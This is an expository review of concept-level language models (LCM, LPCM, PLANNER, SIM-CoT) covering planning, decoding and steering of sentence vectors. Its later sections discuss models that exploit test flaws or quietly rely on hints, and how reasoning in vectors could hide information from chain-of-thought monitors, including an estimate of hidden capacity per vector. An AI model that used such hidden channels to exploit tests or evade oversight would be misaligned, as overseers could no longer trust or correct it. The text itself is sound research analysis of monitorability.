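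To look for a plan, researchers could train a probe, a small network that takes the hidden state at the third sentence and predicts the embedding of the sixth. A good prediction would not be enough to show a plan, because the first three sentences already make some sixth sentences more likely than others, and a powerful probe could work this out for itself. The contextualizer computes its states entirely from the earlier sentence vectors, so the states can't contain any information about the future that those vectors lack. To find out whether LCM has already extracted this information, researchers could train the same simple probe directly on the SONAR vectors. If the probe predicted the sixth sentence much better from the hidden states, LCM would have computed something about later sentences in advance.

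Researchers would also have to show that LCM uses the information the probe finds. They could replace the part of the state that the probe relies on with the corresponding part from another story, keep the fourth and fifth sentences the same, and see whether the sixth shifted toward the other story. Keeping a sentence the same is easy in LCM because it only requires setting one vector. Barrault and colleagues evaluate LCM's generated sentences, not its hidden states, so their results don't answer this question.

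### A plan vector at each paragraph break

Barrault and colleagues also tried giving LCM an explicit plan, similar to the outlines or summaries of upcoming text that other researchers have used to guide token-level models. They start from the idea that every text has an overall structure. A scientific paper, for example, usually describes a problem before it proposes a solution.

*Large Concept Models: Language Modeling in a Sentence Representation Space* proposes using two models together. LCM generates sentence vectors until it predicts a break concept, a vector that marks a paragraph break or a similar change of topic. A separate planning model then produces a plan for the next stretch of text, and LCM continues with the earlier sentences and the plan as context.

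The version they built, the Large Planning Concept Model (LPCM), is simpler. It is a single model that predicts sentences, breaks and plans. Each plan is a single vector, called a plan concept. In the flood story, LPCM might predict a break after the pupils go home, then a vector for "The town recovers from the flood", and then vectors for the next paragraph's sentences.

Ordinary documents don't come with such plans, so the researchers created them. They split their documents into paragraphs with Segment Any Text, because most datasets have no reliable paragraph marks. They kept each paragraph under ten sentences and merged very short ones with their neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B-IT, a token-level model from Meta, then wrote a topic description for each paragraph. The researchers told it to write at most one sentence, in as few words as possible, without being generic. Their example was a passage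 in which Superman finds a ruined neighbourhood and recognises it as a challenge from an old enemy, Voltar. A good description mentions that Voltar appeared and challenged him, rather than just saying "Superman".

According to the paper, Llama described each "preceding segmented paragraph". This presumably means each paragraph produced by the splitting step, since describing the paragraph before the break would give a summary instead of a plan.

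The data contained roughly 30 billion tokens in about 320 million paragraphs and 1.5 billion sentences, so one plan concept covers just under five sentences on average.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary One-Tower LCM without break or plan concepts. It had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. They fine-tuned both models to follow instructions and tested them on held-out examples from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. Llama-3.1-8B-IT rated the coherence of each output from 0 to 5, without seeing the break and plan concepts. LPCM averaged 2.82 and the ordinary LCM averaged 2.74. The difference was significant at the 99.9% level in a paired t-test, which compares the two models' scores text by text.

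### How much the coherence scores show

The difference is statistically reliable but small. Barrault and colleagues give the scores as 2.82 ± 0.62 and 2.74 ± 0.70. They don't define the figures after the ± sign, but these are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. On that reading, the size of the difference is

$$d=\frac{2.82-2.74}{\sqrt{(0.62^2+0.70^2)/2}}\approx 0.12$$

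or about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen LPCM text would beat a randomly chosen text by the ordinary LCM about 53% of the time. With enough texts, even a difference this small becomes significant. About 1,500 pairs would do, even if the two scores in each pair were unrelated.

Both models score between 2 and 3. The rating instructions define a 2 as text that has some coherence but is still difficult to understand, and a 3 as moderately coherent text.

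Llama-3.1-8B-IT also both wrote the topic descriptions that LPCM learned from and judged the results. The researchers removed the plan concepts before scoring, so any resemblance between those concepts and Llama's own sentences couldn't affect the scores directly. But if the plans made LPCM's paragraphs more like Llama's writing, and Llama scores such writing higher, the scores would rise without any gain in coherence. On an earlier dataset of human ratings, Llama's ratings agreed moderately with people's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). This was still better than the coherence model from the 1.6-billion-parameter comparison.

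The scores also don't show that the plans caused the improvement. LPCM also learned where paragraphs end, and its two extra vectors per paragraph make the sequence about 40% longer, so it performs more computation for the same text. A useful control would be an LPCM trained on the same descriptions shuffled among the paragraphs. It would have the same number of vectors, but the plans would contain no information about what comes next.

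The plan concept does better than the ordinary trajectory on three of the tests, because it precedes the paragraph, covers several sentences and is much shorter than the text. The SONAR decoder should also be able to turn it into a short sentence, which would give an overseer something close to an outline, one paragraph at a time. But the paper doesn't test whether the text follows the plan. LPCM could predict a vector for "The town recovers from the flood" and then write five sentences about another storm. Its text might still be more coherent than the ordinary LCM's, because learning to predict topic descriptions could improve its hidden states even if the plans didn't affect what it wrote.

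One check would be to decode each plan concept and see whether it matches the next paragraph better than it matches other paragraphs of the same document. A stronger test would be to replace the plan concept with one for an evacuation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the new paragraph describes an evacuation.

### Predicting the type of sentence to come

Several months before LCM appeared, Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024) measured how often a model follows its plan. In *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, they gave a token-level model a separate planner that predicts an "abstract writing action" for each sentence. They considered using the sentence's embedding as the action, but thought it would be too hard to predict because there are so many possibilities. Instead, they sorted the embeddings of Wikipedia sentences into 1,024 clusters and used each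 cluster's average as an action. The average may not match any real sentence, but this does little harm here because no decoder has to turn it into text.

Many of the clusters correspond to parts of an article. One large cluster contains sentences about where people were born, another about their degrees, and another about their careers. Biographies tend to cover these in order, so the planner can learn to predict them. Other clusters correspond to topics. One of the largest is about Italian people and places, and would be less useful in an outline.

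The planner computes a probability for each action from the embeddings of the sentences so far. The language model then uses the predicted action and all earlier tokens to write the next sentence. The planner predicted the right action 24.7% of the time.

To measure how much the content of the plan helps, Cornille and colleagues trained a control model that received the same uninformative action for every sentence. They also trained two versions of the planned model, one with the planner's predicted actions and one with the true actions, and tested both with predicted actions. The last column shows how typical the generated articles' order of sentence types is, according to a small model of real Wikipedia articles.

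| Actions in training and testing | GPT-2 small, perplexity | OLMo 1B, perplexity | GPT-2 small, perplexity of the action sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 | 352.8 |
| Predicted in both | 25.55 | 11.46 | 205.9 |
| True in training, predicted in testing | 26.94 | 11.99 | 91.6 |
| True in both | 23.92 | 10.99 | – |

The predicted actions lower perplexity by 4% for GPT-2 and 3% for OLMo, and the articles have a more typical structure. (An article that contained only the most common sequences of sentence types would also score well in the last column.)

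The researchers then checked whether each generated sentence belonged to the cluster that the planner had chosen for it. The model trained on true actions followed the plan about 40% of the time, and the model trained on predicted actions only about 20%. The first model learns to rely on the actions it is given because they are always right in training. The second learns to give them less weight because the planner's predictions are wrong about three-quarters of the time. As a result, the second model predicts text better, but its plan is a less reliable guide to what it will write.

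A rate of 20% or 40% is far above the 0.1% expected from choosing at random among 1,024 equally likely clusters. But the planner predicts what usually comes next, so some sentences would match its choice even if the model never used the plan. Cornille and colleagues don't report the control model's rate, which would show how many.

In their experiments, perplexity improved as they increased the number of actions to 8,192 and then got worse, because finer clusters contain more information about a sentence but are harder to predict. LCM's targets are finer still, with a separate one for practically every sentence. An external planner also worked better than one inside the language model, by 0.81 points of perplexity when they fine-tuned all the parameters. This gives some support to the two-model design that Barrault and colleagues envisaged, though it comes from a different kind of model.

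A writing action covers only one sentence. In a follow-up, *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) extended the planner to sequences of five or ten actions. The planner could also sample several possible sequences at each point, and the language model could use all of them. With ten samples, perplexity fell from 25.56 when planning one sentence ahead to 25.35 for five and 25.32 for ten. Mai et al. attribute the small final gain to the uncertainty of the distant future.

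With a single sampled sequence, perplexity was 25.76 even when the sequence extended ten sentences ahead, worse than the 25.54 of the original planner, which always used its most likely action. Mai and colleagues' method therefore works best when it samples several sequences, which serve as forecasts. The planner makes new ones at every sentence boundary, and the text doesn't have to follow any of them. An overseer who read ten such sequences would learn which continuations the planner rates as likely, but not which sequence the text will resemble. The researchers compared the sequence of actions in generated articles with that in the real ones, but found no clear trend and concluded that the measure is noisy.

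### Generating a whole paragraph's vectors first

Diffusion can also work on many vectors at once, so that early and late parts of a text are developed together. *PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues at Apple, 2023) generates whole paragraphs this way. An encoder compresses a text of up to 512 tokens into 16 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. To generate a new text, a diffusion model starts with 16 vectors of noise and refines them together in 30 steps. A decoder then writes the text from the finished vectors, one token at a time.

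All the content is therefore in place before the decoder writes the first word. But the finished vectors are closer to a compressed draft of the whole paragraph than to an outline. For a text of 512 tokens, there is one vector for every 32 tokens, compared with one for every 10 to 20 in LCM, and the decoder can reconstruct real texts of several hundred words from these vectors with BLEU scores between 77 and 87.

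The unfinished vectors are more like an outline. When Zhang and colleagues decoded them partway through the diffusion process, early steps gave generic, less fluent text, and later steps filled in the details. Most factual errors also appeared late, sometimes replacing text that had been correct. Comparing the decoded text from different steps could therefore help an overseer find details that the source doesn't support.

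The researchers tested control over a whole text by asking for positive or negative hotel reviews. According to a separate classifier, 94.9% of PLANNER's reviews had the right sentiment, compared with 70.2% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 96.7% for real reviews. In some examples, they kept the same starting noise and changed only the requested sentiment, and the new review had similar content but the opposite opinion. This comes close to testing whether changing the plan has only the intended effect, but the researchers changed the model's input, not the vectors, and they show only examples. Some other systems also generate an embedding for the continuation of a text and steer it.

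PLANNER also repeats itself less than GPT-2. After a prompt that called a hotel horrible three times, GPT-2 kept writing about disgusting food when it always chose the most likely token, while PLANNER moved on to the staff, the price and the carpet. When both models completed ordinary hotel reviews, 1.6% of PLANNER's four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 4.5% for GPT-2 and 1.5% for people. PLANNER may repeat less because it plans the paragraph as a whole, but its decoder also has less to copy because it works from the 16 vectors instead of the repetitive prompt.

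In a human evaluation of 300 hotel reviews, judges found PLANNER's text more informative than GPT-2's in 55% of comparisons and less informative in 39%. VIB is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same pretrained encoder and decoder as PLANNER but has no diffusion stage. PLANNER's lead over VIB in informativeness was smaller, at 49% to 43%, and the judges found the two about equally human-like. The gain from generating the vectors by diffusion may therefore be modest.

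### Upcoming text in the activations of token-level models

Token-level models may plan too, without producing a plan that anyone can read directly. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) used SONAR to look for such plans. They count a model as planning a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it. This standard is easier to meet than the four tests, because the information need not affect the text. They note that a complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there, and that failing to find a plan wouldn't prove there is none.

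They had Llama-3.2-3B write about a million texts and recorded its activations at the blank lines between paragraphs. They then tried two ways of decoding the activations:

- A linear map, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs, converts the activations into a SONAR vector for the next paragraph. SONAR's decoder turns the vector into text. A map this simple can't do much inference of its own.
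- The program copies the activations into a second run of Llama that has no other context, and lets it continue writing.

The table compares the results with the paragraph that Llama actually wrote. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the subject and details matched.

| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | At least a related subject | At least basic shared details | Details with some supporting facts |
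|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with no context | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Llama with only the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Activations, through the linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Activations, copied into a second run | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Llama with the full context, writing again | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations are about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. In one example, the real paragraph is about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, but the linear map and SONAR produced a fluent paragraph about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. An overseer reading that output would have learned the topic but been misled about details such as the year and city.

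Even the match in subject may be weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Each prompt gave the text's title and listed topics to cover, so the activations could represent the subject of the whole document. The baseline without context doesn't rule this out, because it also lacks the prompt. Comparing the decoded text with other paragraphs of the same document would show how much of the match is specific to the next paragraph.

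The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the activations just after the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 54% had at least a related subject, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the actual outline. The researchers suggest that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't represent its plan in a form that a linear map can extract. SONAR may also have contributed to the poor results, since it was trained mostly on short sentences and had to represent a list of bullet points in one vector. An outline about student loans came out as a list that repeated "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times.

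To find out when information about the next paragraph appears, Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They copied the activations from individual tokens into a run without context and measured how similar the text this run produced was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 for activations from before the paragraph break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. They call the model relatively myopic because it seems to plan a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

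A late plan isn't necessarily a weakness. If the prompt names both topics, the model doesn't have to keep the second one active while it writes about the first, because it can get the second from the prompt when it reaches the break.

In a related experiment, the researchers combined activations from two runs, one about to discuss kidney disease and the other monster trucks. Activations from the middle layers, about 60–80% of the way through the network, most influenced which topic the second run wrote about. This shows that the activations can determine a paragraph when the model has no other context. In the original run, the model also has the prompt and the earlier text, and might write the same paragraph without those activations. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the information they decode causes the text.

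LPCM also predicts its plan concept at the paragraph break, so it may make explicit something that token-level models already compute there. The explicit version would be easier to test, because researchers could replace a plan concept by changing one vector. In Gemma, the information is spread over several layers and perhaps several tokens, so researchers would first have to work out which activations to replace.

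## Does the decoded text show what the model is computing?

A concept-level model passes information from one sentence to the next only through its vectors, so researchers can replace an LPCM plan concept with a single change. After LCM finishes the fourth vector of the flood story, the program can delete the noisy vectors that led to it and everything the layers computed along the way, because the fifth vector depends only on the first four and on new random noise. (Software may keep some of the layers' results to save time, but it can always recompute them.) Anyone who saved the vectors and the random numbers could restart LCM at any sentence and get the same continuation.

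In this sense, the concept trajectory is a complete record of what later sentences depend on, as the tokens are in a token-level model. But a person can read tokens exactly as the model receives them, whereas LCM continues from a vector and the person reads only the text decoded from it.

The decoded text also doesn't show how LCM gets from one vector to the next. To produce a sentence, the Two-Tower model runs its 13-layer denoiser 40 times in a row, for a total of 520 layers. A 32-layer token-level model runs through about as many layers in sequence (480) to produce a 15-token sentence, but it outputs a readable token after every 32 layers.

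An overseer could decode LCM's estimate of the clean vector after each of the 40 steps, much as Zhang and colleagues decoded PLANNER's unfinished paragraphs. The earlier estimates are still partly averages, and it is unclear what they would look like as text because Barrault and colleagues evaluate only LCM's finished vectors.

### How much could a vector hide?

Suppose the software stores each of a vector's 1,024 numbers in 16 bits, or 16,384 bits in total. SONAR uses NLLB's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a 20-token sentence can hold at most

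$$20 \times \log_2 256{,}000 \approx 359 \text{ bits}$$

Real sentences hold less information, since most sequences of 20 tokens make no sense. About 16,000 of the vector's bits therefore can't show up in the text. Many different vectors must decode into the same sentence, and the differences between them could affect what LCM writes next. For example, two vectors might both decode into "The school sent its pupils home", but one leads LCM to write about the engineers next and the other about a second storm.

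This is only an upper limit, and it gives no evidence that LCM's vectors contain anything hidden. Most of those bits describe differences that are probably too small to matter. Suppose LCM ignores any difference smaller than the mildest noise in Barrault and colleagues' fragility test, where noise makes up a tenth of the variance of each rescaled coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of

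$$1{,}024 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}\right) \approx 1{,}700 \text{ bits}$$

That is still almost five times what the sentence can hold. Quant-LCM has a firmer limit of 832 bits, set by its codebooks.

LCM's training doesn't reward using this spare capacity. It penalises any hint about later sentences in a predicted vector. The hint also can't improve later predictions, because training discards each predicted vector and uses the real sentence's embedding as context for the next prediction.

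That would change if developers let LCM continue from its own vectors during training and rewarded it for a correct final answer. Training would then reinforce any hidden content that made a correct answer more likely.

### Replacing each vector with its decoded text

A direct test is to make the model continue from the text. After each prediction $\hat h$, a program decodes the vector, encodes the resulting sentence and gives the model the new vector instead:

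$$h = E\left(D(\hat h)\right)$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $E$ the encoder. If the later sentences stay the same, whatever the decoded text left out had no effect on them. SentenceVAE always works this way, so its predicted vectors can't pass anything to later sentences that isn't in the text.

The later sentences could change even if the vector has no hidden content, because re-encoding moves the vector a little and the diffusion process can turn a small difference into a different sentence. Researchers would have to run each story many times from different noise and compare the range of continuations. They would also need a control that moves each vector the same distance in a random direction.

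Re-encoding may even improve results, because it replaces a slightly wrong vector with one that represents a real sentence. The clearest sign that the original vector holds useful hidden content would be a loss of accuracy from re-encoding that the random control doesn't cause.

Barrault and colleagues' round-trip distances don't settle this for LCM, because they don't show what it would write after a re-encoded vector.

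### A reasoning model that can work with or without text

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) come closest to running this test in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, though on a different concept-level model. They adapted GPT-2 to solve problems by predicting one vector for each reasoning step. An ordinary language model would write these steps out as text, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

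The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the problems, then started the encoder, the decoder and the model that predicts the vectors from the result. The encoder's final hidden state at the last token serves as the embedding. They tried two kinds:

- For a semantic embedding, the encoder receives one reasoning step and the decoder has to reproduce it. This worked for at least 98.5% of steps in all four kinds of problem.
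- For a contextual embedding, the encoder receives the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder has to write the next step. The vector therefore represents where the reasoning is going. In one version, a contrastive loss also pulls this vector toward the semantic embedding of the correct next step and away from those of other steps.

The prediction model receives the question as ordinary tokens, followed by one vector for each earlier step. Training uses the same word-based loss as *SONAR-LLM* and adds a contrastive loss that compares the prediction with the true vector. Like LCM, the model trains on vectors of real steps rather than its own predictions.

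When solving a problem, the model can either continue directly from its predicted vectors or have each one decoded and re-encoded first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on logic puzzles (ProsQA), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), and planning how to rearrange seven blocks (Blocksworld).

| Method | Logic | Common sense | Mathematics | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
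| Answer only, no steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| Semantic, direct | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Semantic, re-encoded | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Contextual, direct | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Contextual, re-encoded | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Contextual with contrastive loss, direct | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |
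| Contextual with contrastive loss, re-encoded | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |

Coconut is an earlier method that feeds a model's final hidden states back in as input, with no requirement that they represent sentences.

For the plain contextual vectors, re-encoding changes accuracy by less than two points on every task, so there is little sign that these vectors passed on useful information that was missing from the text. The contrastive version loses 4.5 points on blocks (380 test questions) and gains 4.8 on common sense (611 questions), but chance could easily produce differences this large. The model may also give different answers to individual questions even when overall accuracy is equal, so comparing its answers question by question would be a stricter test.

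On mathematics, however, semantic vectors do 9.3 points better when the program re-encodes them, the only large effect in the table. This suggests that re-encoding removes errors that would otherwise build up from step to step. Hwang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding random noise to the vectors. Accuracy fell faster when the model continued directly from its vectors than when it went through text, and faster on mathematics than on common sense, which further supports this explanation.

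The researchers suggest that the plain contextual vectors do well on the logic puzzles because they can represent several possible states at once. The contrastive loss makes this harder by tying each vector to one sentence. If they are right, an overseer who decoded one of these plain vectors would see only one of those states. But accuracy falls only from 92.6% to 91.4% when the model has to continue from single decoded sentences, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on carrying the other states forward in the vector. The contextual encoder may work out the alternatives again when it rereads the question and the steps.

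The plain contextual vectors do much better than written chain of thought on logic, about as well on common sense, and worse on mathematics and blocks. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues reported each model's best test score among several training checkpoints. They did this for the baselines too, but they had more versions of the sentence model to choose from. They also observed that the advantage of written chain of thought often grew with model size.

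### Decoding the layers with SentenceLens

To see how the model arrives at a step, Hwang and colleagues run the hidden state from an intermediate layer through the sentence decoder, a method they call SentenceLens. In one example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the possible answers include "have fun" and "catching fish". During the model's first step, the layer 19 state decodes into a general sentence about eating and energy. The layer 22 state decodes into a sentence about a person looking for a way to satisfy their hunger.

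The model answers "catching fish", but the last three finished steps before the answer decode into sentences about fishing as something people do outdoors, for recreation or for fun, which would better support "have fun". Only the intermediate layers decode into a sentence about fish as a direct source of food. An overseer who read only the finished steps would probably have predicted the wrong answer.

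One possible explanation is that the finished vectors contained something about food that the decoder left out. The model may also have answered from the question, which it can still access word for word, or it may have reasoned badly. GPT-4o mostly rated the decoded steps above 3 out of 5, but below written chains of thought, and soundness was their greatest weakness.

In another example, the question is what men's hair begins to do that causes a receding hairline. An early layer decodes into a sentence about balding, but the model's final answer is "thin out" instead of the correct "fall out". Hwang and colleagues interpret this as the model finding the right answer early and then drifting away from it. However, a sentence about balding would fit either answer.

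SentenceLens decodes intermediate states using a decoder trained only on finished embeddings. As with predicted vectors, the text can be fluent even if the decoding is wrong. As a control, researchers could decode the same layers while the model works on an unrelated question, and check that people can match the decoded sentences to the right question. To find out whether a decoded thought affects the answer, they could replace the hidden state at that layer and see if the answer changes.

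### Looking for features in SONAR vectors

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to examine a vector without the sentence decoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list that it learns:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, $A$ is the small set of features active for this sentence, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength.

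In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan first compared four sparse autoencoder designs with 16,384 features each, then trained a larger one on SONAR embeddings, with 131,072 features and an average of 64 active at a time. For each feature in the larger one, they gave an open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, the ten sentences that activated the feature most strongly and asked it to describe what the sentences had in common. One description was "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat".

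The same language model then tested each description by picking out the sentences that matched it from a mix of four that strongly activated the feature and eight random ones. It made no mistakes with the cat feature. Pochinkov and Darmawan caution that one model both wrote and tested the descriptions, so a high score shows only that it was consistent with itself. The test is also rather easy. The model would probably have scored just as well with the description "sentences about animals", because eight random sentences are unlikely to mention many animals.

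A second reason for caution is that a feature with a clear label may reflect patterns in the input text rather than anything the network has learned to compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random parameters and found features about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers.

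The features could still provide a useful check on LCM. A program could decode a predicted vector, re-encode the text, and compare the active features of the two vectors. If the cat feature were strong in the predicted vector but absent after re-encoding, the decoder would probably have left out a cat. Researchers could also measure how much of a predicted vector the features fail to explain. A larger remainder than for real sentences would mean that the vector differs from a normal embedding, but the difference could be an error or extra information. Pochinkov and Darmawan trained their autoencoder on embeddings of real sentences, so researchers would first have to test how it handles predicted ones.

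### Is reasoning in vectors harder to monitor?

Safety researchers now rely on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so they worry about models that reason in vectors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction often write that they are doing so. An automated monitor can flag such passages before the model acts.

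They give two reasons why this works. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and on hard enough problems they must. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned language from human writing.

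The first half of this argument also applies to LCM, with sentence vectors in place of tokens, but the second half doesn't carry over directly because people can't read vectors. Korbak and colleagues therefore name reasoning in a continuous space as a threat to monitoring, since a model that reasons this way might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. They recommend that developers consider this when choosing an architecture, and that researchers study hybrids that keep some of the reasoning visible. The concern has persisted in later work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for successful monitoring, and vector-based reasoning threatens the condition that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex problems. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also includes vector-based reasoning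 among the reasons monitoring might stop working.

Defenders of concept-level models can reply that sentence vectors come with a decoder, unlike the hidden states that Coconut feeds back into the model. Coconut is trained only to make these states help produce the right answer, whereas LCM is trained to make each predicted vector close to the embedding of a human-written sentence. SONAR's decoder stays fixed while LCM is trained, so the training can't change how the decoder translates a given vector.

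Having a decoder isn't always enough, however. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the models to exploit hints, so that there would be enough cases to detect. They then added the correct answer to a question as the user's own guess. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor had to detect this using only the run with the hint.

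One of their models, SIM-CoT, reasons in vectors and has a decoder trained to turn each vector into a written reasoning step. The table compares it with a model that writes its reasoning, built from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each score is the probability that the monitor rates a random case of hint use as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The columns marked "new" are for datasets that neither the models nor the monitors were trained on. The other two columns are calculated from the reported changes in score.

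| What the monitor receives | Mathematics | Mathematics, new | Common sense | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SIM-CoT's answer alone | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Answer and text from SIM-CoT's decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Answer and likeliest tokens for each vector | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT's activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

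The text from SIM-CoT's decoder adds almost no information beyond the answer itself. On common-sense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector. Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier findings that models like this answer such questions just as accurately with the vectors removed. The vectors may therefore have contained little reasoning to decode.

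Written reasoning had a clear advantage only in mathematics, where the model's answer contradicted the last step it had calculated in 79% of cases with hint use, compared with 4% of other cases. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is in words or vectors. But they tested only small models and one kind of misbehaviour. The best monitor for SIM-CoT in mathematics, which had access to activations, was also barely better than guessing on new common-sense questions.

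LCM's decoder has an advantage over SIM-CoT's because it writes the model's actual output, so every reader would notice if LCM's vectors always decoded into the same phrase. Hwang and colleagues' model is an intermediate case. All its vectors are decoded during training, but when the model continues directly from its vectors, only the last one has to be decoded into text.

Token-level models may also be catching up in this respect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. One network describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, much like a round trip through SONAR. A LessWrong post, *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, argues that in extremely large models, reasoning in vectors might even be easier to interpret than written reasoning, although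 the author puts the chance that this is wrong at about 80%.

Developers of a concept-level model can also build re-encoding into the system permanently, so that the model always continues from text alone. A 20-token sentence could then pass on at most 359 bits, down from 16,384. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that, for the plain contextual vectors, accuracy would hardly suffer but most of the savings in computation could disappear. On the block problems, their model needed 28.6 billion operations when it continued directly from its vectors and 52.3 billion when it went through text, compared with 58.7 billion for a written chain of thought. An overseer would still have to trust that the model uses the words in the same sense as people do, and Korbak and colleagues warn that even written reasoning doesn't guarantee this.

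## Can people steer the text by changing the vectors?

An overseer who decodes a vector and dislikes where the text is heading will want to change the vector. Barrault and colleagues claim that their design, LCM, "facilitates local interactive edits by a user", but they report no experiment on this, and nobody else seems to have published a steering test on LCM. The evidence comes from experiments on sentence vectors alone and from two related models that produce a vector for a whole continuation before writing it.

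### Editing a sentence, moving a vector, changing a plan

Suppose LCM's fourth vector for the flood story decodes into "Classes resumed on Thursday." The overseer could intervene in three ways:

- Replace the vector with the encoding of a different sentence, such as "Engineers inspected the pillars."
- Move the vector in a chosen direction, for example away from hopeful sentences and toward gloomy ones, without writing a new sentence.
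- Change a vector that describes text still to come, such as LPCM's plan concept for the next paragraph.

Replacing a vector with the encoding of a rewritten sentence amounts to editing text. A user of a token-level model can do the same by deleting the sentence about classes, typing the one about engineers and letting the model continue from there. The new vector contains only what the encoder got from the user's words. LCM lets the user write the replacement in any language that SONAR supports, but the software has to store the user's wording separately, because SONAR's decoder might paraphrase it.

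Moving a vector and changing a plan vector would both be new ways to steer the text. No sentence corresponds to a shift such as "30% gloomier", and a plan vector influences the text without being part of it. The closest equivalent in a token-level model is an instruction in words, such as "make the rest of the story gloomier". The vectors are therefore useful for steering only if they work better than an instruction, or work where an instruction doesn't.

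### Arithmetic on sentence vectors

The simplest way to move a vector $x$ is to add another one:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

For sentiment, $v$ could be the average vector of positive sentences minus the average vector of negative ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces* (2019) examined 60 patterns of sentence edits and found that simple vector operations corresponded to meaningful edits. But most of the patterns changed a single word, and one of the two encoders represented a sentence by averaging its word vectors, so the operations may have captured differences between words rather than sentences. The researchers left decoding the edited vectors to later work.

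Researchers can decode an edited vector to see how the edit changes the text. *Optimus* (2020) added the difference between two sentences' vectors to a third sentence's vector, decoded the result, and reported that style transferred consistently in its examples. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) measured what the text loses in such edits. The researchers moved sentence vectors along a sentiment direction $v$ and checked the decoded sentences with a sentiment classifier.

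| Size of the step | Sentences with the intended sentiment | BLEU against the original sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| $1.5v$ | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| $2v$ | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

BLEU has to fall somewhat, because turning praise into complaint requires changing some words. But a score of 7.3 means that few of the longer runs of words survived. The edit that reliably changed the sentiment also replaced most of the sentence and made the text less fluent.

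Kersting and colleagues moved in even steps through SONAR's embedding space from "I like to run in the park" to "I like to walk in the library". A quarter of the way along, the vector still decoded to the first sentence. Halfway, it decoded to "I like to walk in the park", and at three-quarters it already decoded to the second sentence.

They also derived directions from a collection of US regulations. For a given sentence, their program finds similar sentences in the collection and averages the steps from each one's vector to the vector of the sentence after it. When they started from a regulation and followed these averages, the decoded text stayed close to the source as long as the steps being averaged pointed in similar directions, but became unstable when they didn't. Vector arithmetic may be most reliable near text that is well represented in a corpus, which would limit its use for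 steering a story somewhere unusual.

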